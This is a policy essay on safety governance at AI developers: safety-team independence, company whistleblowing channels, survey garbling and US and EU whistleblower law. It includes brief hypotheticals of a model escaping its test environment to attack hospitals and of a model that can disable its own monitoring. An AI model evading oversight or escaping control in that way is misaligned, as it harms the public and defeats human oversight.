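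Companies that grow quickly reorganise often, and researchers may get more done after moving into a product group. But a manager who wanted to get rid of a difficult team could give the same reasons.

### Losing touch with the work

OpenAI's explanation for breaking up the Superalignment team points to a serious objection to independence. People who work separately from the engineers may not find out what the engineers are doing, and the engineers may not listen to them. The Columbia and Boeing investigations both contain evidence for this, even though both recommended more independence.

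At NASA, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that system safety specialists were separate from mainstream engineering and had too little power to affect the shuttle's design. At Boeing, some employees who did certification work hesitated to discuss compliance with other colleagues, and vice versa. Interviewees told the FAA panel that people could see an ordinary discussion as interference once it became contentious. The panel thought the lack of open discussion during design might be hampering the engineering. Some certification engineers outside Washington state, where Boeing does much of its airliner work, also felt isolated.

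The engineers who train a model may notice odd behaviour weeks before a formal evaluation. They are more likely to mention it to someone at the next desk than to a separate department. A safety team with the power to stop a launch could hear even less, because a casual remark to one of its members might delay the engineer's own team by a month.

However, none of the four controls requires safety staff to work separately from developers. An evaluator could work with a training team every day while a board committee set her budget and decided whether to promote her. The Navy's reactor programme similarly took technical and funding authority away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. It left safety with the engineers who owned the technical requirements, rather than simply handing it to a separate group of overseers. Senior headquarters staff also spent periods in the field to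 stay familiar with the work. At Boeing, the panel recommended clarifying that certification staff could mentor colleagues without this counting as interference.

Evaluators who work alongside a training team may grow loyal to it and hesitate to raise concerns that would set back its work, even if their salaries are secure. The Columbia investigators warned that quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center, who worked within the directorate that prepared shuttles for flight, could become too "familiar" with the programmes they oversaw. Rotating evaluators between teams would weaken such loyalties, but some of what they had learned would be lost with each move.

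A developer could reduce the conflict by giving safety staff an automatic right to read training logs and test results, so that they don't need anyone's goodwill to learn the basic facts. Safety staff would still need the engineers' trust to hear about doubts that nobody had written down.

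## Company reporting channels and anonymity

An evaluator whose manager has rejected her warning can take it to someone else through the company's formal reporting channel. This bypasses the managers in between, but the recipients usually work for the company too, so she may want to remain anonymous. In a June 2024 open letter, AI company employees asked for a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI.

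### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which the company revised in January, explains what happens to a report. The policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report anonymously through an Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024, according to the announcement OpenAI (2026) published with the policy.

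OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that its products, models or services could pose a risk of harm to customers, other people or society. Its examples include failure to comply with the *Preparedness Framework*, gaps in red-teaming, weak protection against known misuse, and new dangers from a model's growing abilities. An employee doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. Good faith requires only a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention, so the policy still protects someone who turns out to be wrong.

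Misconduct is a separate category. It covers breaches of law or company policy, including intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI promises much more to people who report misconduct than to people who report a safety concern:

| Stage | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the Integrity Line and others. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days | Ordinary discussion if possible, but Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. No deadline for a reply |
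| Identity protection | Names go only to those who need to know. The Integrity Line allows anonymous messages in both directions | The same |
| Triage | OpenAI sends the report to the right team | Compliance reviews it with experts on the subject |
| Conflict-of-interest check | Before OpenAI assigns the report | None promised |
| Investigator | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security | No formal investigation |
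| Decision | The investigator agrees the outcome with "the appropriate manager" | Compliance can leave the decision where it is or escalate the concern |
| Feedback | An update within 30 days, barring special circumstances | A notice when the review ends, with no deadline |
| Appeal to the board | None promised | None promised |

Suppose an evaluator finds that her manager left the most alarming runs out of a report on a model's hacking skills. If Compliance thinks he did this to get around the safety policy, it can treat the case as misconduct. Someone without a conflict of interest then gathers documents and interviews the people involved. If Compliance instead sees a disagreement about which runs were valid, it treats the case as a safety concern and checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information.

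Compliance can therefore close a safety concern without finding out whether the evaluator was right. It may conclude that the company has made, or is making, a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved. OpenAI's reason is that such concerns take a lot of context to assess and that people can disagree about them in good faith. This is fair, because a compliance officer can't rerun a cyber evaluation, and formally investigating every technical dispute would leave researchers feeling accused.

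Compliance can help the evaluator most by sending her concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The concern would then reach people her manager doesn't control. But Compliance decides whether to escalate, and the policy gives her no right to insist.

OpenAI forbids retaliation in obvious forms, such as demotion, and in subtle ones, such as a pattern of isolating someone. Its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Managers need to be able to criticise the work of someone who has filed a report, but a hostile manager could describe a retaliatory review in the same words. OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after some kinds of misconduct case. It doesn't mention such a check after a safety concern, and a check that early could miss retaliation in a promotion round months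 later.

AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* makes three more criticisms, which the group calls preliminary. OpenAI's promise not to retaliate may be voluntary and not legally binding. The company gives no assurance that it won't use lawyer-client confidentiality to keep its investigations out of court. It's unclear how separate the people handling reports are from Legal, HR and the executives.

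### What other developers have published

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it the first that a major AI company had released without pressure from regulators or a scandal, although a Californian law requiring an anonymous internal channel was about to take effect. OpenAI first published its own policy in October 2024, after an outcry over non-disparagement agreements that stopped former employees from criticising the company.

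Anthropic's published policy has a much narrower scope than OpenAI's. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic leaves other misconduct to documents it had not released. A researcher who thinks the Responsible Scaling Policy itself has become too weak, for example because Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause, apparently has no breach to report.

Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was still Jared Kaplan. He shares release decisions with the chief executive, so an employee who believes a release broke the company's policy would be reporting to one of the two people who approved it. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to the company's president instead.

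At the other large American developers, outsiders have only fragments to read. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a half-yearly rating by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. By then neither Google DeepMind, Meta nor xAI had a full whistleblowing policy that the public could read:

- Google DeepMind staff come under Google's public code of conduct, which lists people to contact and forbids retaliation. In a survey answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company offered this code as its public policy and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing.
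- Meta refers in its code of conduct to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that outsiders can't retrieve. It was also writing rules for reports about AI risk, which would allow anonymity. Those reports would end up with an internal governance body, the Director of Alignment and Risk, and the Chief AI Officer, who might well be responsible for the model in question.
- xAI says its employees may report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. It has told the institute more about its internal arrangements in a survey but has published no policy.

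### Scores for policies

The institute also graded the quality of each developer's arrangements from 0 to 10 on 29 points, giving zero where it had no information. It counted the companies' answers to its survey as well as their own documents, so Google DeepMind could score almost as high as Anthropic without publishing a full policy.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
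| Channels and coverage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The developers scored highest on which reports they say they will accept and lowest on what they do after receiving one. Of all nine companies in the index, only Google DeepMind scored any points for letting employees appeal the result of an investigation (5 out of 10). None scored any for watching for retaliation for a year after a case closes, having outsiders certify the reporting system, or measuring whether the system works. OpenAI scored 2 for protecting people who report that a company deceived outside evaluators or suppressed test results.

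Some of the scores are doubtful. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time, but OpenAI sets those deadlines only for reports of misconduct. It also gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, even though OpenAI's policy describes it. Correcting both scores to reflect how the policy treats safety concerns would lower OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 4.8. That would not change its rank, but the differences between the top three are too small to mean much.

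Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety policies on "speak-up culture", among other criteria. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 each scored 90%. Anthropic earned its score by promising an anonymous way to report breaches, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. G42 described clearly defined reporting channels. The score is based on written commitments, so a company could earn 90% even if its employees were afraid to use the channel.

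### The campaign for publication

AIWI began its *Publish Your Policies* campaign in July 2025 with support from more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, lawyers and academics. It asks companies to publish their reporting policies in enough detail for an outsider to judge who is protected, who investigates and how long the process takes. It also asks for evidence of results, such as the number of reports, what the company did about them, how many people complained of retaliation, and how many left after reporting.

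When the campaign began, five of its six target companies had not published a policy. Anthropic had published one by December 2025, leaving four. The Information said OpenAI's revised policy followed similar steps by Anthropic and could put pressure on other developers. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that Google had become more transparent about its policy. But the institute's evidence from the following June showed no full policy from Google, Meta or xAI.

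Companies lose little by publishing their reporting policies, which contain no trade secrets, and employees can then compare employers' promises before they accept a job. Some companies in other industries also publish statistics on whistleblowing cases, including 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study that AIWI cites. No major AI developer had done so when AIWI made its comparison. Anthropic came closest by promising to monitor compliance with its policy and to use internal and external reviews. During a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic had also informally shared some information on how much staff used its channel.

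### Whether anyone answers

The most direct way to test a reporting channel is to use it. Eugene Soltes, a professor at Harvard Business School, contacted the integrity hotlines of nearly 250 companies for *Paper versus Practice* (2020). About a fifth had obstacles that would have hindered a real report. An assessor who read only these companies' policies would have given them credit for having a hotline. A fifth is a minimum estimate of failure, because a company that answers an enquiry promptly may still mishandle an accusation against a senior executive.

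A board member at an AI developer could easily repeat the test. For example, the board could agree to submit a few invented concerns each year, each describing a realistic technical problem. It would record how long Compliance took, which experts it consulted, and whether the concern reached the Safety and Security Committee. Afterwards, someone would have to tell the people who had spent time on the reports that they were false.

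There is also evidence that frequent use of a reporting channel is a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports tended to have fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and to pay smaller amounts. One explanation is that managers who hear about problems early can fix them before a regulator or court gets involved. But a well-run company may have both more trusting employees and less wrongdoing, in which case the reports themselves might prevent very little.

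The finding applies only partly to AI. Companies are fined or sued for harms that someone has discovered and can blame on them. An ignored warning about a dangerous capability may have no visible effect for years, so a developer could have a clean legal record even if its reporting channel is useless.

### Why few reports may mean fear

The number of reports depends on how many concerns staff have and what share of them they report. A developer whose staff have 40 concerns in a year and report 10% of them would receive four reports, while one whose staff have 10 concerns and report 80% would receive eight. An outsider who assumed that fewer reports meant fewer problems would wrongly conclude that the first developer had fewer problems.

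A board that receives few reports needs a second measure that doesn't depend on the channel to tell whether staff have few concerns or are afraid to raise them. It could survey staff about concerns they have kept to themselves. It could also look at the share of reports that are anonymous, since a rise in that share while the total stays flat suggests that staff have become more afraid.

Limited evidence suggests that many AI staff would not use their company's reporting channel. AIWI interviewed current and former staff at leading developers and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask about it. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." A former insider claimed that managers automatically found out when someone took training on how to report,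 which would make even learning about the channel risky.

The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, which introduces a podcast interview with AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, adds two findings from the group's survey work. Most staff at leading developers didn't know whether their employer had a whistleblowing policy. Roughly half of the respondents doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. A confidential conversation with an outside expert might help them decide, which a promise of protection doesn't do.

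These findings are weak evidence of how common such views are, because they come without a sample size and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblowing group. AIWI has since designed a larger survey with Coventry University, covering staff at six developers, and promises a report. Respondents can skip every question, including which company they work for, which makes it harder for AIWI to exclude people who don't work at any of the six. It plans to screen them out partly by asking questions that only an insider would understand and by monitoring how people move through the survey. On its recruitment page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also describes monitoring "metadata on survey completion", and a nervous employee might notice the discrepancy.

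Fear of internal channels may be reasonable. AIWI reports that 75% of people with successful cases at the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021 had first raised the problem inside their company, but that people who had done so made up 95% of the retaliation cases the agency documented. These figures describe different groups, so comparing them gives only an illustration. If the groups were the same, people who started internally would have suffered retaliation at about six times the rate of those who went straight to the regulator (0.95/0.75 divided by 0.05/0.25). A higher rate for people who report internally makes sense, because a manager can't punish someone for a report he doesn't know about.

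### Why a missing name may not hide anyone

OpenAI says it can't access the technical data that would reveal who sent an anonymous report through its Integrity Line. A manager might still identify the sender by working out who knew the facts in the report.

If only four people saw the test result that a report describes, a manager with no other information has a 25% chance of guessing the author. If one of the four had already objected in meetings, he might think her three times as likely as each of the others to have written it, which makes the probability 3/6, or 50%. He can then leave her off the next project without proving that she wrote the report. A colleague could also suffer for a report she wrote.

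An evaluator could protect herself by leaving out details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. Naming the model, the test and the date makes the report useful but narrows down who could have written it. Follow-up questions create the same problem. Compliance may ask why the evaluator distrusts a score, and perhaps only one person at the company could answer.

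Expert review makes it harder for an employee who reports a concern to stay anonymous, because the people best able to judge a claim about a rare capability are often her own colleagues, who may recognise her arguments or her writing. An accountant who reports fraud at a large bank may be one of hundreds with access to the same invoices, whereas some AI safety teams are small enough to meet in one room. A developer could improve anonymity by letting many more people see test results, but this would increase the risk of leaks.

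### Hiding real complaints among false ones

Economists have suggested protecting people by adding false complaints on purpose. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analysed a manager who can threaten to punish anyone who reports him. Applied to a safety team, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the board investigates only after a report, an investigation tells the manager that somebody on his team reported him.
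2. He can therefore threaten to retaliate whenever the board investigates. If the threat works, nobody reports, and he never has to carry it out.
3. Now suppose the board also investigates some teams from which it has received no report. An investigation no longer proves that anyone spoke.
4. To keep the threat credible, the manager would have to punish his team even when everyone had stayed silent. That is costly for him, and it gives staff less reason to stay silent.

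This leads the board to carry out some unnecessary investigations. The board must also avoid responding too strongly to reports, or the manager could still infer a lot from its actions.

A survey can use the same idea, called garbling. The software records every "yes" as "yes" but changes a random share of the "no" answers to "yes". Anyone whose recorded answer is "yes" can then truthfully point out that the software may have changed it.

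Laura Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested garbling with workers at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh, in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). They surveyed workers by phone about how their managers treated them. Some workers answered ordinary direct questions, and others knew that the system would record a random subset of answers as complaints. After allowing for the false complaints, the researchers found that garbling raised reporting of all three kinds of mistreatment:

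| Kind of mistreatment | Reported when asked directly | Approximate rate with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 14% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 7% |

Direct questions had missed most of the physical and sexual harassment. The researchers also tried building rapport between interviewers and workers, and removing the information that linked an answer to a team, but neither significantly increased reporting. Workers may have put more trust in a recorded answer that nobody could use as proof than in a friendly interviewer or a promise to collect less data.

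An AI developer could ask its staff each quarter, "Has anyone pressed you to soften a test result?" Suppose 10% have been and say so, and the software records each "no" as "yes" with probability 0.2.

- The recorded rate of "yes" is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28, or 28%.
- The company knows how often the software changes an answer, so it can recover the true rate as (0.28 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.1, or 10%.
- The probability that a given "yes" is real is 0.1/0.28, or about 36%.

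A manager who saw a researcher's recorded "yes" would more likely than not be wrong to conclude that she had complained. The protection is incomplete, because the "yes" still raises his estimate of the chance that she complained from 10% to 36%. A recorded "no" is always real, so it shows that the person did not complain.

This works well for a large group but badly for a small team. With 20 people, about six would have a recorded "yes", and two of those would be real. A team of 20 with no complaints would still produce six or more recorded "yes" answers about one time in five. The standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimated rate) is √(0.28 × 0.72/20)/0.8, or about 13 percentage points, so an estimate of 10% is compatible with true rates from zero to above 30%.

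Changing fewer answers makes the estimate more precise but exposes people more:

| Share of "no" answers recorded as "yes" | Chance that a "yes" is real | Standard error, 20 people | Standard error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.05 | 69% | 8 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.2 | 36% | 13 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.4 | 22% | 19 points | 2.6 points |

A board could therefore use garbling to learn whether pressure on evaluators is common across a company of several thousand people, and whether it is getting worse. But the board couldn't reliably tell which small team has the problem. To find out, it could look more closely at several teams, including some chosen at random, so that the choice of teams didn't identify anyone.

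Staff would also have to believe that the software keeps no copy of their original answers. If they already distrust the company, it could publish the code or ask an outside body to run the survey.

Garbling suits yes-or-no questions that the company has thought of in advance. An evaluator who has found that a model can disable its own monitoring needs to explain what she saw, and she can't do that with a "yes" that has a 64% chance of being false. She still has to send a detailed report, and her colleagues may guess who wrote it.

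## What the law protects

If colleagues guess that an evaluator wrote an anonymous report and her employer then punishes her, she may need to rely on the law. Whether she has a claim depends on whom the statute protects, what they can report and to whom, what they must believe, and who has to prove what. The statute also determines what she can win and how soon.

Suppose a researcher at an AI developer in California learns that the next training run will reward a model for breaking into computer systems, with most of the monitoring switched off to save computing power. No law specifically forbids this. She thinks the model could escape its test environment and attack hospitals. She tells her manager, who ignores her. She then writes to a regulator. When nothing happens, she talks to a newspaper, and the company fires her.

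### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, a typical example, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that something breaks a law or regulation and who tells a public agency, a superior or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee can be wrong about the violation but must have a legal rule in mind. The section therefore probably doesn't protect a safety researcher who reports a danger without a legal rule in mind, even if she is right about the danger.

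Staff complained about this gap in their open letter of June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) use the Hugging Face break-in as an example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in and warned a public body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees.

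Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states. Its Labor Law protects an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. The employee normally has to try to alert the employer before going to a public body, as our researcher did. Illinois has had a similar rule since January 2025. An employee in New York would therefore have a much better claim than a colleague in San Francisco who sent the same warning about the same plan.

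### California's law for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Staff can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or certain colleagues with the power to correct the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk.

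A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A researcher might meet that test if she reasonably fears attacks on many hospitals, but not if she expects the model to shut down one clinic. She has to estimate casualties before anyone has studied the danger, which is much harder than showing that somebody switched off the monitoring.

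The other route doesn't require her to estimate casualties. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety policies, so if the company's policy promises monitoring during training, the plan breaks the law and she can report it. But developers decide what their policies promise, and the less they promise, the less their staff can report as a breach.

SB 53's employee protections cover only people whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator qualifies, but an engineer on the training team with the same information may not, and contractors don't. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The narrow definition matters a great deal for someone who can point only to a danger,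 not to a breach of the law. It matters less for reports of lawbreaking, because the engineer could report a breach of SB 53 and rely on section 1102.5, which covers employees in general.

Large developers must also give these safety staff an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and tell officers and directors about reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's own policy offers less to someone with a safety concern, since it sets no deadline for a reply. Directors who are told about a report will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

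### European protection, including for some public statements

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive can protect an employee who talks to a newspaper. Since August 2026 it has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it is technically lawful. Because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, a training plan that breaks no Californian law could count as a breach in the EU.

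The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can go public if she has reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. She can do so sooner if she reasonably believes the public faces imminent danger. If her employer then punishes her, the employer has to prove that it had other, justified reasons.

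The European AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions. For about the first eight months, anyone who used it to report a breach of the AI Act lacked the full protection of the EU Whistleblower Directive. Protection also depends on location, because the directive works through the national laws of member states. An employee in Paris can bring a claim under French law, but one in San Francisco probably can't.

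### What a share listing adds

Securities law protects people who report that a company has deceived its investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers staff of companies with publicly traded shares, even if they complain only to a manager. Staff of private companies have less protection. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the Dodd-Frank Act covers them only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's planned listing would therefore mainly help employees who want to raise such a complaint inside the company. Google's and Meta's employees already have this protection.

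A company's stock market listing does little to protect an employee whose concern is public safety. Our researcher could use Sarbanes-Oxley if the company had assured investors that it monitored every training run. If its prospectus had instead warned that its models might escape control, the plan would be consistent with what it had told investors, and she would have no deception to report, even though the danger to hospitals would be the same.

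The table applies each law to the researcher's three disclosures, assuming she works where that law applies. It includes the federal bill that the next part describes.

| Law | Telling her manager | Telling a regulator | Telling a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Protected only if she reasonably suspects lawbreaking | Same | No protection |
| California's SB 53 | Protected if her job covers safety risks and she reasonably fears a catastrophe or a breach of SB 53 | Same | No protection |
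| New York and Illinois law | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | Same, though New York usually expects her to alert the employer first | No protection |
| EU directive | Protected if the plan breaks the AI Act or defeats its purpose | Same | Protected in an emergency or after the authorities fail to act |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Protected only if the plan also involves deceiving investors | Same | No protection |
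| Federal bill (not yet law) | Protected if the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger | Same, and she may also tell Congress | No protection |

### The federal bill

The main proposal for national protection is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties.

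| Question | The bill's answer |
|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever the employer's size |
| What can they report? | Security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, breaches of federal law connected with AI, and failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |
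| To whom? | Regulators, law enforcement, the US attorney general, Congress, supervisors, and colleagues with the power to act |
| What must they believe? | Reasonably, that the conduct falls into one of those categories |
| Who must prove what? | The employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway |
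| What can they win? | Their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and damages, including legal costs |
| How soon? | They complain to the Labor Department, and can go to a federal court if it reaches no final decision within 180 days |

Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, stresses that employees would not have to prove that anyone broke a law. The rules of proof would also help them, because the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Suppose a court thinks there is a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the researcher anyway in a reorganisation. The company would win under the ordinary civil standard, which requires only a probability above 50%, but it would probably lose under the considerably stricter clear and convincing standard. SB 53 divides the burden of proof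 in the same way.

The bill forbids employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, harassing or blacklisting someone for reporting. The ban on blacklisting matters because the field has few large employers, and a former manager could end someone's career by privately warning the others not to hire them.

The phrase about failing to respond appropriately is the least certain part of the bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete those words. If the words stay, a researcher would have to establish both that there was a danger and that the company didn't respond appropriately, which the bill doesn't define. The company could offer any response as a defence, even a cosmetic one, and courts might take years to settle what counts as appropriate.

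The phrase also creates a timing problem. When the researcher first tells her manager about the plan, the company has had no chance to respond, so it could argue that no failure has happened yet. On that reading, the bill would protect her second warning better than her first, even though the first could change the plan most easily. A court might well reject the argument, because the bill requires only a reasonable belief, but she would have to decide whether to speak before any court had ruled.

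She could also miss a deadline. Under the bill, she must complain to the Labor Department before she can sue, and those complaints follow the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that gives employees 90 days to file. If courts apply that limit, someone who waits four months before consulting a lawyer will be too late. The six-year period that Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes for bringing a claim applies to lawsuits.

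### In Congress

In June 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups urged Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican whose committee handles the bill, to back it. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that advises employers, noted that the groups cited retaliation and non-disclosure agreements. But a year later, Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, listed no action since the bill went to Cassidy's committee the day it was introduced.

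Grassley then tried to bypass the committee. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In late September he asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November, but did not identify who or what had stopped it. The delay is therefore poor evidence of employers' lobbying or of any particular objection, since a bill can also stall because a committee has other priorities.

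*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, and that much of the argument was about chip exports to China. Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will control the committees from January. Any bill that Congress has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. Support from both parties should make that easier, though it did not get this bill out of committee in 18 months.

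The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws could also change what employees can report. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, would set federal duties and bar states from imposing their own on transparency, audits and incident reporting. A November version would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The same article describes a Utah bill that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a state House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House said it opposed the bill.

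A coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) argued that the whistleblower bill "only fulfils its potential" if the country has meaningful AI laws. This is plainly true of reports about lawbreaking, because if Congress removed a state duty without replacing it, an employee could no longer report a breach of it. The argument applies less to reports of danger, which the bill protects even when no law has been broken. Detailed safety duties would still help there, by giving a court something to compare the company's response against.

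### Pay, visas and outside testers

Gitau and colleagues propose changes that fit how AI developers employ people, including one concerning equity. They cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares an employee would have received later.

If back pay doesn't include equity, most of the benefit of doubling it disappears. An engineer out of work for a year would lose $557,000 in total pay, of which about $240,000 to $312,000 would be cash. Doubling the cash would give her $479,000 to $624,000, roughly what she lost. If back pay included equity, she would receive about $1.1 million. Neither figure covers any rise in the value of shares she had to give up, which could be the largest loss at a fast-growing company.

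Workers on visas face a more urgent problem. Many AI researchers can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them, and someone on the common H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. The bill would make her wait 180 days before she could go to court, so she might have to leave the country first. Gitau and colleagues suggest treating the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation and letting the employee stay and work while her complaint is pending.

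Outside evaluators may have no protection. A tester at a non-profit has an employment contract with that organisation, not with the developer whose model she is testing. If she finds that the developer published only its favourable results, the bill probably doesn't protect her against the developer. Congress and the courts have already closed similar gaps in Sarbanes-Oxley. The proposed amendment would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would probably include the embedded evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit.

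Gitau and colleagues also want courts to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does for some claims. The employer could still rebut the presumption. A manager could avoid the presumption by waiting until day 91, but that would give the employee more time to work on the evidence.

Their most ambitious proposal would protect public disclosures of unclassified information when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. They acknowledge that American law has no precedent for letting employees go straight to the public. The proposal would help our researcher with her third disclosure, which no American law in the table protects.

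### Contracts that buy silence

A legal right to speak is of limited use to someone who has signed a contract that seems to take it away. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, although this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. He had already earned that equity as pay, so the agreement in effect made keeping it conditional on not criticizing the company.

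After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not cancel former employees' vested equity and released most of them from their non-disparagement terms. The Right to Warn letter then asked AI companies to stop using such terms to block criticism about risk, and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The amendment that Gitau and colleagues propose would write a similar protection into law by covering employees whose earlier reports led to no adequate action.

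In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on a complaint to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could also deter staff from approaching regulators. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone from impeding communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can break that rule even if no employee was silenced.

SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to stop covered safety staff from making protected reports. The federal bill would prevent employees from signing away their rights, but it would not forbid a company to present them with an intimidating agreement. Gitau and colleagues want to add a ban on such agreements, modelled on the SEC's rule. Under the current text, an employee who knows the law could ignore one, but an employee who thought it was enforceable would stay silent.

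### How claims fare

Sarbanes-Oxley shows that strong protections can fail in practice. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, according to two senators' objections that Gitau and colleagues cite. It dismissed many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary rather than the listed parent company, without considering whether the employer had retaliated. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

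In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), the legal scholar Richard Moberly examined the department's decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went on to administrative judges. Although the standard of proof favoured employees, many lost on legal points, such as whether the law covered them or whether they had filed in time.

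These figures probably understate what the law achieved. Employers have a reason to settle strong claims, which removes them from the count of decisions, and employees may have filed weak ones while the law was new. The figures also exclude retaliation that never happened because a company's lawyers advised against it. But a safety researcher deciding whether to speak would be unwise to assume she would win.

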